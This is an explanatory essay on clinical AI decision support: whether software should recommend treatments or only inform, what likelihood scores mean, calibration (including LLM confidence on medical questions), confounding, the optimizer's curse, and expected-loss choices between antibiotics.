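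The advocates' reply is most convincing when the top scores are close, because the doctor can then see that the order means little. When the first option scores 0.9 and the second 0.4, the list recommends the first about as firmly as a single recommendation would. This is appropriate if the scores are accurate and account for everything that matters to the patient.

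## The case for information without a recommendation

Some researchers want software to describe the likely outcomes of each treatment, or the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and to let the clinician and patient choose without a recommendation.

Lawton and colleagues argue for giving clinicians information without a recommendation mainly on grounds of liability. A clinician who can only accept or replace a recommendation risks becoming what they call a "liability sink", taking blame that would otherwise fall on the people who designed, bought and approved the software. In their diabetes example, the software might be less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. A doctor who knows nothing about the training data cannot allow for this, but may still be liable for starting insulin on the software's advice. Patients also have reason to sue the doctor first, because a claim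 against a software company under English product liability law is harder to win.

They compare the doctor to the driver of a partly self-driving car. In many Tesla collisions, they write, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact, too late for the driver to react, yet the driver might well be liable. Both the doctor and the driver supervise a system without a good way to tell when it is wrong. The comparison is a little unfair, though, since a doctor usually has longer than a second and can examine the patient.

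The harm to clinicians can also be psychological. Some develop depression or post-traumatic stress after an incident that hurts a patient. Many learn something from the incident that helps them prevent another, but learning is difficult if nobody can work out why the software made its mistake. Lawton and colleagues fear that clinicians will learn only to stop using the software.

Their alternative is to show the predicted effects of each treatment. They admit that this may not remove the doctor's liability, but they think doctors would accept liability more readily for a decision they had understood and made themselves. That is reasonable for the last step, where the doctor weighs one outcome against another. But the doctor has no more control over the predictions than over a recommendation. If the software understates the risk of a heart attack on one drug, a doctor who reasons perfectly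 from that figure can still choose the wrong drug.

### The Shared CAIRE study

Many of the same researchers then tried out several kinds of decision support on doctors, in a project called Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation). Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, a white paper, describe six models:

| Model | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Traditional | Nothing; the clinician works without AI |
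| 2. Prevalent AI | Gives a recommendation, which the clinician accepts or replaces |
| 3. No recommendation | Picks out useful figures, predictions and considerations from the patient's record |
| 4. Recommendation with information | Gives both |
| 5. Conversational, for efficiency | Talks to the patient and agrees on a decision, which the clinician signs off or rejects |
| 6. Conversational, for quality | Talks to the patient, then passes the conversation and a recommendation to the clinician, who sees the patient and decides |

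The researchers recruited 21 clinicians from two specialties, ranging from trainees with two years' experience to consultants. The diabetes doctors had to decide whether to start a patient on insulin, and the obstetric doctors whether to advise a caesarean section. Actors played the patients, and the AI was simulated, using output the researchers had written in advance. Each clinician held three consultations, using a different one of the six models each time, and gave interviews afterwards.

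Each specialty had three cases. In one, the software's advice agreed with clinical guidelines, and in another it contradicted them. In the third, the right course was unclear, but the software oversimplified the case and presented only one of the options.

One obstetric patient had previously given birth by caesarean at 26 weeks and had a vertical scar, a well-established reason to avoid a vaginal birth. The software recommended a vaginal birth anyway. A doctor who saw this recommendation with no supporting information said "it made me second guess myself quite a lot". The doctor added that a panel of experts would blame the doctor for being put off by the output.

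Lawton and colleagues call the pressure to go along with such advice "algorithmic deference". It differs from automation bias because the doctor need not trust the software. A doctor may think the advice is poor but follow it anyway, fearing they will later have to explain why they rejected it. Every clinician in the study expected to be liable if a patient came to harm.

The clinicians generally preferred Model 3, which gave them figures such as the risk of the womb tearing during labour, without a recommendation. One said "I much preferred the output that was just stats". Several already knew about the risks but could not remember the numbers, and liked having them ready to show the patient. They were also more likely to tell the patient about the software when using Model 3 than when using any other model. Some found recommendations impersonal. One obstetric doctor complained that the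 software did not account for a patient's trauma from her last delivery, which the doctor considered an important reason for choosing a caesarean.

Another group of clinicians (27 or 28; the white paper contains both figures) reviewed transcripts of the consultations. English courts judge negligence partly by whether a responsible body of doctors would support what the doctor did, and the review roughly imitated that test. The reviewers agreed with the outcome 73% of the time and rated 10% of consultations below expectations. These figures combine all the models, so they cannot show whether doctors made better decisions with Model 3.

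From these results, Lawton and colleagues drew seven recommendations:

1. AI tools should give clinicians information and not recommendations.
2. Governments should revise product liability before health services allow AI tools to make recommendations.
3. AI companies should give clinicians enough training and information to make them comfortable taking responsibility for using a tool.
4. Clinicians should not treat an AI tool as a senior colleague.
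5. Clinicians should use informed discretion about telling patients that they have used AI.
6. Companies should design tools together with the people who will use them.
7. Tools should provide neither too much information nor too little.

Lawton and colleagues say that the first recommendation applies only until the law changes, and that software which recommends treatments may have value after that. But a fairer law would not give the software information about a patient's last delivery, so the complaint about impersonal advice would remain.

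The study is better evidence of what clinicians like than of what helps them. It was a simulation with few participants, and each used only half of the models. One diabetes doctor used Models 2, 5 and 6, so never tried the one the group preferred. The recommendations were also wrong or too simple in two of the three cases in each specialty. That was a sensible way to study disagreement, but doctors might have liked recommendations more if most of them had been good.

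Model 3 did not satisfy everyone. One diabetes doctor, who had used Models 3 and 6, described acting as "a vessel to communicate the facts" and felt freer in consultations without AI. Another reported feeling guilty and exposed after disagreeing with the output, and Lawton and colleagues also attribute this remark to Model 3. If so, a doctor can feel overruled even by software that makes no recommendation.

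The preference for plain information may not extend to other tools. In Kleinerman and colleagues' antidepressant pilot, physicians found predictions alone less useful than a ranking based on their own weights.

### Evidence for and against a diagnosis

Outcome forecasts are mainly useful for choosing treatments. For diagnosis, *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against the possibilities the clinician is considering.

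Miller illustrates this with two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. He thinks most decision support resembles Bluster and has little else to offer if you find its answer unconvincing.

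Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. The software highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses. The doctor clicks on one of them, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), and sees that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine another diagnosis in the same way.

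Miller believes this fits how experts think, which is usually to form a hunch quickly and then test it. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Software can help with that search by listing the evidence against the doctor's hunch, but not by justifying its own answer.

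*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions. It uses a measure called the weight of evidence, which in its usual form is:

weight of evidence = log [P(finding if the disease is present) / P(finding if it is absent)]

Suppose bleeding occurs in 60% of basal cell carcinomas and 20% of other lesions. The likelihood ratio is 3, so its logarithm is positive and bleeding supports the diagnosis. If itching occurs in 10% of the carcinomas and 40% of other lesions, the ratio is 1/4 and itching counts against the diagnosis. If the two findings are independent in both groups, together they multiply the odds of carcinoma by 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, which lowers a 20% probability to about 16%.

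A doctor who had the starting probabilities and all the weights could calculate the score that the screen leaves out. Few would do so, but separate weights also help when a finding turns out to have another explanation. If the patient mentions that the change of colour is just sunburn, the doctor can disregard that finding and keep the rest, which isn't possible with only a probability of 16%.

Evaluative AI still has some of the problems of lists. In Miller's example, the software has already set aside four of the seven diagnoses. If the patient has one of those four, good evidence about the other three may only make the doctor more confident in a mistake.

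### Whose decision is it?

Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that when a doctor follows a recommendation, the decision may not really be the doctor's own, and that this may be a problem even if the patient recovers and nobody sues.

He distinguishes three questions about responsibility. Accountability is about who deserves blame or praise, and answerability is about who can justify the decision. Attributability, his main concern, is about whose values the decision reflects. For example, a careful doctor's cautious choices reflect the doctor's character.

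Recommending a treatment requires assumptions about what the treatment is for and which side effects are acceptable. If the doctor follows the recommendation without knowing or endorsing those assumptions, the decision partly reflects somebody else's values. Zeiser's medical example is a neural network that predicts which treatment other physicians would give a patient with breast cancer. Even if its predictions are accurate, the doctor cannot tell what those physicians cared about. They may have been more willing than this doctor to accept severe side effects for a small gain in survival.

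The most obvious reply is that doctors already rely on other people's judgement when they follow guidelines or ask a colleague. Zeiser accepts that some of this is unavoidable and suggests that ownership of a decision may come in degrees. But guidelines usually include their reasons and a colleague can answer questions, while the values in a machine-learning model may be hard to find.

Zeiser's argument is also an objection to hidden values more than to recommendations. He suggests two other remedies, making the software's values clear enough for the doctor to endorse or letting the doctor adjust them. The sliders in the antidepressant pilot allowed this adjustment, and the software still produced a ranking. A forecast can contain hidden values too, because someone has to decide which outcomes to predict and which patients to learn from, and Zeiser points out that these choices also depend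 on values.

It is also unclear how much ownership should matter when it conflicts with the patient's health. A patient with a kidney infection would presumably prefer the drug most likely to cure them safely over one that better expressed the doctor's character. The argument is more persuasive for end-of-life care, because Zeiser notes that people can disagree there about the aim of treatment. Even then, the patient's values should usually count for more than the doctor's.

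### When a table of forecasts becomes a scored list

The invented kidney infection example shows how little forecasts and scores can differ. If we assume that a drug clears the infection whenever it works against the bacterium, the first column below repeats the model's four probabilities. The other two columns are also invented.

| Drug | Clears the infection | Kidney injury | Later bowel infection |
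|---|---|---|---|
| Ceftriaxone | 86% | 2% | 3% |
| Ciprofloxacin | 74% | 2% | 2% |
| Gentamicin | 91% | 10% | 1% |
| Meropenem | 98% | 2% | 4% |

The drugs are in alphabetical order, and none is best in every column. To choose between gentamicin and ceftriaxone, the doctor has to decide whether a five-point higher chance of a cure is worth an eight-point higher risk of kidney injury. The table does not include an answer to that question, so it presents forecasts without recommending a drug.

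If the last two columns were deleted, each drug would have a single number, and anyone could put the four numbers in order at a glance. The table would effectively be a scored list, and sorting the rows from highest to lowest would save the doctor only a second or two. Adding a fourth column labelled "overall" to the original three would have much the same effect, because the designers would have decided how many cures outweigh one case of kidney damage.

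A table of forecasts therefore becomes a scored list when it reduces each option to a single figure, because the doctor can then rank the options, even if they appear in alphabetical order. Miller warns that probabilities may make people fixate on the most likely option, just as a recommendation does. One of his suggestions is to show a set of likely options and perhaps withhold the probabilities. Lawton and colleagues also reject recommendations, but they want the doctor to see the numbers.

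Even the full table makes one drug look best. Meropenem has by far the best chance of clearing the infection, and the only disadvantage shown is a slightly higher risk of bowel infection. The table has no column for antibiotic resistance, the main reason to avoid meropenem, because resistance mostly harms future patients. The designers could add one, but they would first have to decide that a forecast about one patient should include harm to others.

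Forecasts can also become recommendations through the way a hospital uses them. Suppose a hospital tells its doctors to use ceftriaxone whenever its chance of success is at least 85%. The forecast then determines the choice as firmly as a recommendation would, and a small model error that raises the estimate from 84% to 86% could change the drug. Lawton and colleagues warn hospitals against creating "de facto recommender systems" in this way, for example by linking a diagnostic tool to a protocol that dictates the treatment.

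Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, describe the same process in heart and lung surgery. A predicted 20% chance of dying around the time of an operation does not show that surgery is wrong, since the patient may be more likely to die without it. Yet "high risk" can come to mean "not a candidate" without anyone arguing for it, and the forecast then becomes what they call an implicit veto. They judge software by how much it influences decisions in practice, whatever its makers call it. This test is sensible, but to apply it a designer needs to know how clinicians use the software as well as what it displays.

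### Time and attention

The main practical objection is that unranked information takes longer to use and is easier to ignore. Miller concedes both points and recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the clinician has time to explore the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also accepts that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. A doctor treating anaphylaxis does not have time for that effort, unlike one planning a birth some weeks ahead.

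In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) tested the idea on 375 members of the public in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts, such as age and education, about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy. Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the person earned more than the median, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

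| Help from the model | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Its probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Its probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, though the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.154). There is much stronger evidence that this group took longer than people who saw only the model's probability. They spent about ten seconds more and apparently gained nothing from it. Only 63% of them opened all the evidence for all four people.

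This is weak evidence about doctors, who have expertise and more at stake than a small bonus. The recommendations in Kornowicz's experiment were also closer to forecasts, since they gave a probability, such as a 70% chance of a high income. The experiment may therefore show only that a single forecast is quicker to use than a list of reasons.

Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues that had the opposite result. Participants sorted houses into price bands. They made better decisions with evidence for each band than with a recommendation, and took no longer. Some evidence was on the screen from the start in that experiment, whereas Kornowicz's evaluative group had to click to see it. Hiding the evidence behind buttons may have been a mistake, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

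In a clinic, how much time the information takes or saves depends on what the doctor would otherwise do. Some of the Shared CAIRE clinicians expected the software to speed up their work because they would not have to look up guidelines. Others disliked searching through transcripts of the software's conversations with the patient. Doctors may save time if they see only a few relevant figures, even if reading a page of evidence would slow them down.

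Information helps only the doctors who use it. Suppose doctors choose well in 60% of cases without help and in 80% after studying a table of forecasts. If only two-thirds of them study the table, the overall figure is about 73%. A recommendation that raised every doctor to 75% would do more good overall, even though the table is better for those who study it.

Leivaditis and colleagues add that ignoring a model can be a failure of care if the model is well validated and consistently outperforms unaided judgement. Software that only informs makes this failure harder to notice. A hospital can count how often its doctors override a recommendation and ask them why, but a doctor who never looks at the forecasts leaves no override to count.

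## What the score measures and whether it is accurate

In the invented kidney infection case, ceftriaxone's score of 0.86 is the chance that the drug is active against the bacterium. On another hospital's screen, 0.86 beside the same drug could mean that doctors chose it for 86% of similar patients, or that a panel of experts rated it highly. A doctor who mistakes one meaning for another can choose badly even if the number is accurate. Developers can use at least five kinds of score.

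| What the score estimates | What 0.8 beside a drug means | Must the scores add up to 1? |
|---|---|---|
| An expert panel's rating | Experts think the benefits clearly outweigh the harms | No |
| Past practice | Doctors chose this drug for 80% of similar patients | Yes, if each patient received exactly one option and the list includes them all |
| Outcome | 80% of similar patients would do well if they took it | No |
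| A technical test | The drug would stop the bacteria in 80% of similar infections | No |
| The model's raw confidence | The model's internal arithmetic produced 0.8 | Only if the designers built it that way |

Scores for past practice add up to 1 because a patient who received one drug did not receive another. When a new drug becomes popular, the scores of older drugs fall, even though those drugs work as well as before. Chances of success need not add up to 1, since several drugs may all work. A model that forces them to do so would turn the four antibiotic scores (0.98, 0.91, 0.86 and 0.74) into 0.28, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.21, making four drugs that would each probably work look likely to fail.

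### Ratings from an expert panel

Researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the RAND/UCLA method in the 1980s to find out how often patients had procedures they did not need or went without procedures they needed. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) defines an appropriate procedure as one whose expected health benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, ignoring cost.

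The researchers first review the evidence and list the types of patient who might have the procedure. Past lists have ranged from about 200 types to more than 3,000. One example is a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, two diseased heart arteries, a moderately weakened heart and a low to moderate surgical risk. Each panel member rates the procedure for each type from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). The members rate once at home, meet to discuss their disagreements, and rate again on their own, without being pushed to agree.

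The procedure is classed as appropriate for that type of patient if the median rating is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. If the panel members disagree strongly, it is classed as uncertain whatever the median. For example, ratings of 1, 1, 2, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9 have a median of 8, but a third of the panel thinks the procedure would do more harm than good. Software that displayed only the median would not show this disagreement.

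To get a probability instead of a rating, a developer can train a model to predict whether a panel would class an option as appropriate. A score of 0.8 would then mean that a panel would do so in 80% of such cases. The score would still be a prediction of expert judgment rather than of the patient's recovery.

Panels are also less consistent when the evidence is weak. Fitch and colleagues cite a US study in which three panels agreed less about hysterectomy than three others did about restoring blood flow to the heart, where the evidence was much stronger. A rating of 5, the middle of the scale, can mean either that the benefits and harms are about equal or that the panel member could not judge.

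### Past orders and reviewed charts

Past practice is the easiest thing for a model to learn, because hospital records already show what doctors ordered. But a model trained on those orders also learns to predict doctors' mistakes. If doctors usually start a treatment too late, the model will give it a low score when the patient needs it.

*Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by having physicians judge which treatments were appropriate. The researchers used an early warning score to find ward patients at four US health systems who were at high risk of cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death. Reviewers read the charts of nearly 4,000 patients and confirmed that 2,480 had deteriorated. For each of these, they recorded one or more treatments they considered lifesaving, whether or not the patient had received them.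 The researchers then trained models to predict the need for the ten most common treatments, using the vital signs, laboratory results and other data on record at the time of the warning.

The reviewers' labels can differ greatly from what doctors had done before the warning. At the health system where the researchers tested the models, the reviewers thought 49 patients needed vasoactive drugs, which support the heart and blood pressure, but only 6 had received one by that point. A model trained on the orders up to then, rather than on the reviewers' labels, would learn that such patients seldom get these drugs.

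The reviewers could choose several treatments for one patient, and the test patients needed an average of 1.7 of the ten treatments. Accurate scores would therefore add up to about 1.7 per patient on average.

Chart review does not completely remove the influence of past practice. The reviewers also read notes written after the warning, including how patients responded to treatment. This helped them work out what had been wrong with the patients, but may also have inclined them to approve of what the doctors did. Of the 300 test patients the reviewers thought needed antimicrobials, 295 received them at some point. The doctors may nearly always have given the right treatment eventually, or the reviewers may seldom have thought of an alternative. Reviewing charts is also slow, which limits how many patients a model can learn from.

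### Outcomes and laboratory tests

An outcome score estimates how a patient would do on each drug, which is what doctors most want to know. It is also the hardest kind of score to learn from records because of confounding, the main weakness of the diabetes dashboard. Doctors tend to give stronger drugs to sicker patients, as in the invented example below.

| Patients | Recovered on the stronger drug | Recovered on the weaker drug |
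|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 280 of 400 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Less ill | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| All | 375 of 500 (75%) | 420 of 500 (84%) |

The stronger drug is better for both groups. Its overall recovery rate is lower only because most of the patients who took it were severely ill. A model with an accurate measure of severity could compare similar patients, but a model without one would score the stronger drug at 0.75 and the weaker drug at 0.84, ranking them in the wrong order.

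Scores of 75% for the stronger drug and 84% for the weaker one would both pass a calibration check, because they match the recovery rates of past patients who took each drug. Calibration on past patients therefore does not show that a model can compare treatments.

Scridon, Halațiu and Cozac (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, make a similar point about drugs for atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. Prognostic models predict what will happen under the care a patient actually receives, and safety models predict the harm from a particular drug. Only a comparative causal model, which estimates how the same patient would do on each suitable drug, could guide the choice of drug. They conclude that validated evidence for using such models to choose these drugs is lacking. Developers can reduce the problem by taking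 the comparison between drugs from randomised trials, as PETRUSHKA's developers did, but trials often exclude the patients whose treatment is hardest to choose.

Technical tests largely avoid confounding, because a culture gives a result for every antibiotic, whichever one the doctor prescribed. But they measure something narrower than recovery. A drug that stops the bacteria in a dish may not reach the infection in the body, or the patient may stop taking it. Doctors also send cultures from only some patients, and the scores may be less accurate for the rest.

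### Raw confidence

Many models that choose between diagnoses finish with a formula called softmax, which converts the model's internal values into positive numbers that add up to 1:

score of option i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Here z is the internal value for an option, and the sum covers every option. Values of 2, 1 and 0 for three diagnoses give scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the model's values were twice as large, the order would be the same but the scores would be 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The formula produces scores that look like probabilities in both cases, so this resemblance is no evidence that 87% of such patients have the first disease.

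Training pushes the scores towards the frequencies in the training data, but a model can fit those patients too closely and then be overconfident about new ones, a known problem with modern neural networks. Softmax is also a poor choice for scoring treatments because it makes the scores add up to 1, so several good drugs could not all score highly.

### Checking calibration

To check calibration, developers run the model on patients it has not seen, group options with similar scores, and count how many in each group prove appropriate. Suppose 820 of 1,000 options scored at 0.9 prove appropriate. The observed rate is 82%, so the model is overconfident by eight percentage points. A doctor who trusted the scores would expect 100 of these options to be inappropriate, but 180 are.

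With 1,000 options, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. If only 50 options had that score and 41 proved appropriate, the rate would still be 82%, but the developers could not rule out chance.

They then repeat the check for other scores. The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps between score and observed rate, weighting each group by its number of options. If half of the options score 0.9 and 82% of those prove appropriate, and the other half score 0.6 and 58% of those prove appropriate, the error is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.05.

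Developers can often correct an overconfident model by fitting a curve that converts its scores into observed frequencies, for example changing 0.9 to 0.82. Applying the same curve to every option will not reverse their order in the list, but using a separate curve for each option may. Either way, developers need data from extra patients to fit the curve and from other patients to test it.

Good calibration is not enough to make a score useful. The reviewers in the deterioration study thought 48% of the test patients needed antimicrobials. A model that scored antimicrobials at 0.48 for every test patient would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a doctor decide who needed them.

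Researchers therefore also measure how well scores separate patients who need a treatment from those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who needs the treatment has a higher score than one who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the deterioration study, the average AUROC across models ranged from 0.66 for anticoagulants to 0.87 for drugs that control the heart rhythm. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving a set of well-calibrated scores would make them too low without changing the AUROC.

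### Other patients and other hospitals

A model's scores can be accurate on average but wrong for a particular group. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 options scored at 0.9 prove appropriate, which matches the score exactly. Those 900 could consist of 752 out of 800 options for patients under 65 (94%) and 148 out of 200 for older patients (74%), so the score would be too high for older patients. Developers can detect this only by checking each group separately, and small groups may have too few patients for a reliable check.

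Calibration can also fail when a model moves to a new hospital. Suppose 10% of infections resist ceftriaxone where the developers trained the model and 20% do at the new hospital. If the patient's age, history and test results are equally strong evidence of resistance in both places, a given patient's odds of resistance are 2.25 times as high at the new hospital. A score of 0.86 should then be about 0.73, but the model will keep producing 0.86 until someone updates it.

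In the deterioration study, the researchers trained their models at three health systems and tested them at a fourth without adjusting the scores. Two older methods, logistic regression and boosted decision trees, were well calibrated at the fourth. The neural networks were poorly calibrated, which the researchers attribute partly to a shortcut in training.

This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The patients at the fourth system were similar in age, sex and race to those at the other three, and the results might have been worse at a very different hospital. The main calibration check also combined all ten treatments, because many had too few cases to assess individually. For example, only 29 of the 622 test patients needed steroids. If the scores for steroids were too high and those for diuretics too low, the errors could cancel out in the combined check but still put the treatments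 in the wrong order for a patient.

Much less evidence seems to exist on whether treatment scores are equally well calibrated for patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds. A hospital that buys such software should therefore ask for these checks or do them itself.

### Probabilities from language models

A large language model can produce a scored list for almost any case. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a sample instruction that asks for the model's best guesses at a diagnosis and the probability that each is correct. The model generates these probabilities as text, like the rest of its answer, so they may not add up to 1 for mutually exclusive diagnoses, and they may not match how often the guesses are right.

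Researchers can also estimate a language model's confidence without asking the model for it. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways. One uses the token probability, the probability the model assigned to each piece of text in its answer. The other asks the model the same question several times and measures how often the answers agree.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with token probability in nine models, using 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. The models typically stated a confidence of 90 to 100 out of 100, often even when they were wrong. Token probability was clearly the better guide to whether an answer was right. For GPT-4o, the best of the nine models, it separated right answers from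 wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with about 0.7 for stated confidence. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.70 and 0.52. However, token probability also tended to be too high.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties.

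| Model | Correct answers | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

The best two models had about half of GPT-4o's calibration error, so stated confidence seems to be becoming more reliable. But a more accurate model is not always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but was overconfident, and its calibration was no better than that of OpenAI's two smaller models.

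Calibration also varied between specialties. The average error was 0.041 for questions about skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since each model answered only 100 questions per specialty. The questions may also have differed in difficulty. Still, the difference is a good reason not to rely on a single average for all of medicine.

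The error measure counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so an error of 0.10 does not necessarily mean at least one confidently wrong answer in ten, although Boie and colleagues suggest it does. A model that was always right but always stated 90% confidence would have an error of 0.10 and no wrong answers.

Results are worse on some harder tasks. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested two small models on questions about medical images. On questions that required several steps of clinical reasoning, stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with every method the researchers tried for improving it. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, 88.4% of the most serious errors came with high stated confidence. Most of the models in these two studies were small or have since been replaced, so newer ones may do better.

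Agreement between a model's repeated answers to the same question is not a reliable measure of confidence either, because a model can make the same mistake every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used this measure and found that even the best models it tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident.

Exam questions also leave out the difficulty of working with incomplete information. Ren and colleagues instead tested 27 ways of estimating confidence on 583 cases, many in the form of conversations, and revealed each case in stages. The results were inconsistent, with some forms of stated confidence doing better than the alternatives on two sets of cases but clearly worse on a third, which came from medical exams.

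Ren and colleagues argue that confidence should depend on how much information the model has about the patient as well as on how well the diagnosis fits. In their example, a model is given stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever and reports 98% confidence in appendicitis before anyone has mentioned diarrhoea. Their method, MedConf, looks up the usual symptoms of the suspected disease, checks which the patient has, which the patient's account contradicts and which nobody has asked about, and combines the results into a score. MedConf did better than the 27 other methods in their tests, though independent researchers should repeat the comparison.

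Nearly all of this evidence is about questions with one correct answer. When a language model gives a score of 0.8 to one of several reasonable treatments, it is often unclear what "correct" means. It could mean agreement with a guideline, with other doctors or with what happened to the patient. A hospital should not use stated confidence as a likelihood-of-appropriateness score until someone has defined "appropriate" and checked the scores against real cases.

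### Why the top score tends to be too high

Even if a model's estimates are right on average, the highest one on a list tends to be too high. Suppose three drugs each have a true 0.80 chance of success, and the model's errors in estimating those chances are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The highest estimate will exceed 0.80 unless all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight.

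Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, show that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. In their illustration, which *Optimizer’s curse*, an online explainer, reproduces, the highest of three estimates for equal options averages 0.85 standard deviations too high. For the three drugs, this gives:

0.80 + 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.84

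The lowest estimate is too low by the same amount, so the highest, middle and lowest scores average 0.84, 0.80 and 0.76. A doctor would see what looks like a clear order of preference among equally good drugs. With ten such drugs, the highest score would average about 0.88, because a longer list is more likely to include a large overestimate.

The bias is smaller when the options really differ, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their paper. If one drug is much better than the rest, it will usually rank first whatever the errors, so ranking first is only weak evidence that its own error is positive. The bias is therefore largest for near-equivalent options. A doctor who picks the top drug from such a list loses nothing on the predicted outcome, but may accept worse side effects for a four-point advantage that does not exist.

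Averaging over every option can hide errors in the scores, because scores that are too high for the top-ranked options offset scores that are too low for the lowest-ranked ones. Developers should also check the top-ranked options separately.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayesian statistics, which combines each estimate with what is already known about the options. In a simple version, the developer moves every score towards the average:

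adjusted score = average + k × (score − average)

Here k is the variance of the true chances divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the true chances and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.05, k is one half, and a score of 0.84 on a list that averages 0.80 becomes 0.82. If the drugs are all equally good, k is zero and every score becomes 0.80. The developer has to estimate how much the drugs really differ, and if that estimate is too low, the adjustment will hide real differences.

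### From scores to a choice

A doctor can combine the antibiotic scores with the other considerations by calculating the expected loss for each drug:

expected loss = (1 − score) × harm of a miss + the drug's own cost

A miss means that the drug does not work against the bacterium. Each drug also has drawbacks, which include side effects, antibiotic resistance and price. This example assumes that these drawbacks total 15 for meropenem, 8 for gentamicin, 2 for ceftriaxone and 4 for ciprofloxacin. It also assumes that the harm of a miss is 100 for a stable patient and 300 for one who is deteriorating. The units are arbitrary, but they must be the same for the drawbacks and the harm of a miss.

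| Drug | Score | Own cost | Expected loss, harm 100 | Expected loss, harm 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meropenem | 0.98 | 15 | 17 | 21 |
| Gentamicin | 0.91 | 8 | 17 | 35 |
| Ceftriaxone | 0.86 | 2 | 16 | 44 |
| Ciprofloxacin | 0.74 | 4 | 30 | 82 |

Ceftriaxone is the best choice for the stable patient, although it ranks third by score, and meropenem is the best choice for the deteriorating patient.

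The best drug changes from ceftriaxone to meropenem when the harm of a miss reaches about 108. Gentamicin has the second-highest score but is never the best choice with these numbers, because ceftriaxone is better whenever the harm is low enough for gentamicin to beat meropenem. A doctor who rejected meropenem as too broad and chose the drug with the next-highest score would therefore give the stable patient the wrong drug.

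A fixed cut-off, such as accepting any drug that scores at least 0.85, ignores these differences between patients. Cut-offs are common in practice and often arbitrary. Gray and colleagues found 35 tools whose developers explained how they turned results into categories, and 17 of them used arbitrary thresholds. One of these tools classed probabilities below 0.5 as low risk and those above 0.75 as high risk.

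The calculation works only if the score is the probability of the event whose harm the doctor is considering. An expert panel's rating is not a probability, and the panel has already taken side effects into account. A score based on past practice also partly reflects the harm of resistance, because doctors who worried about resistance chose meropenem less often. Adding that harm to the calculation would count it twice.

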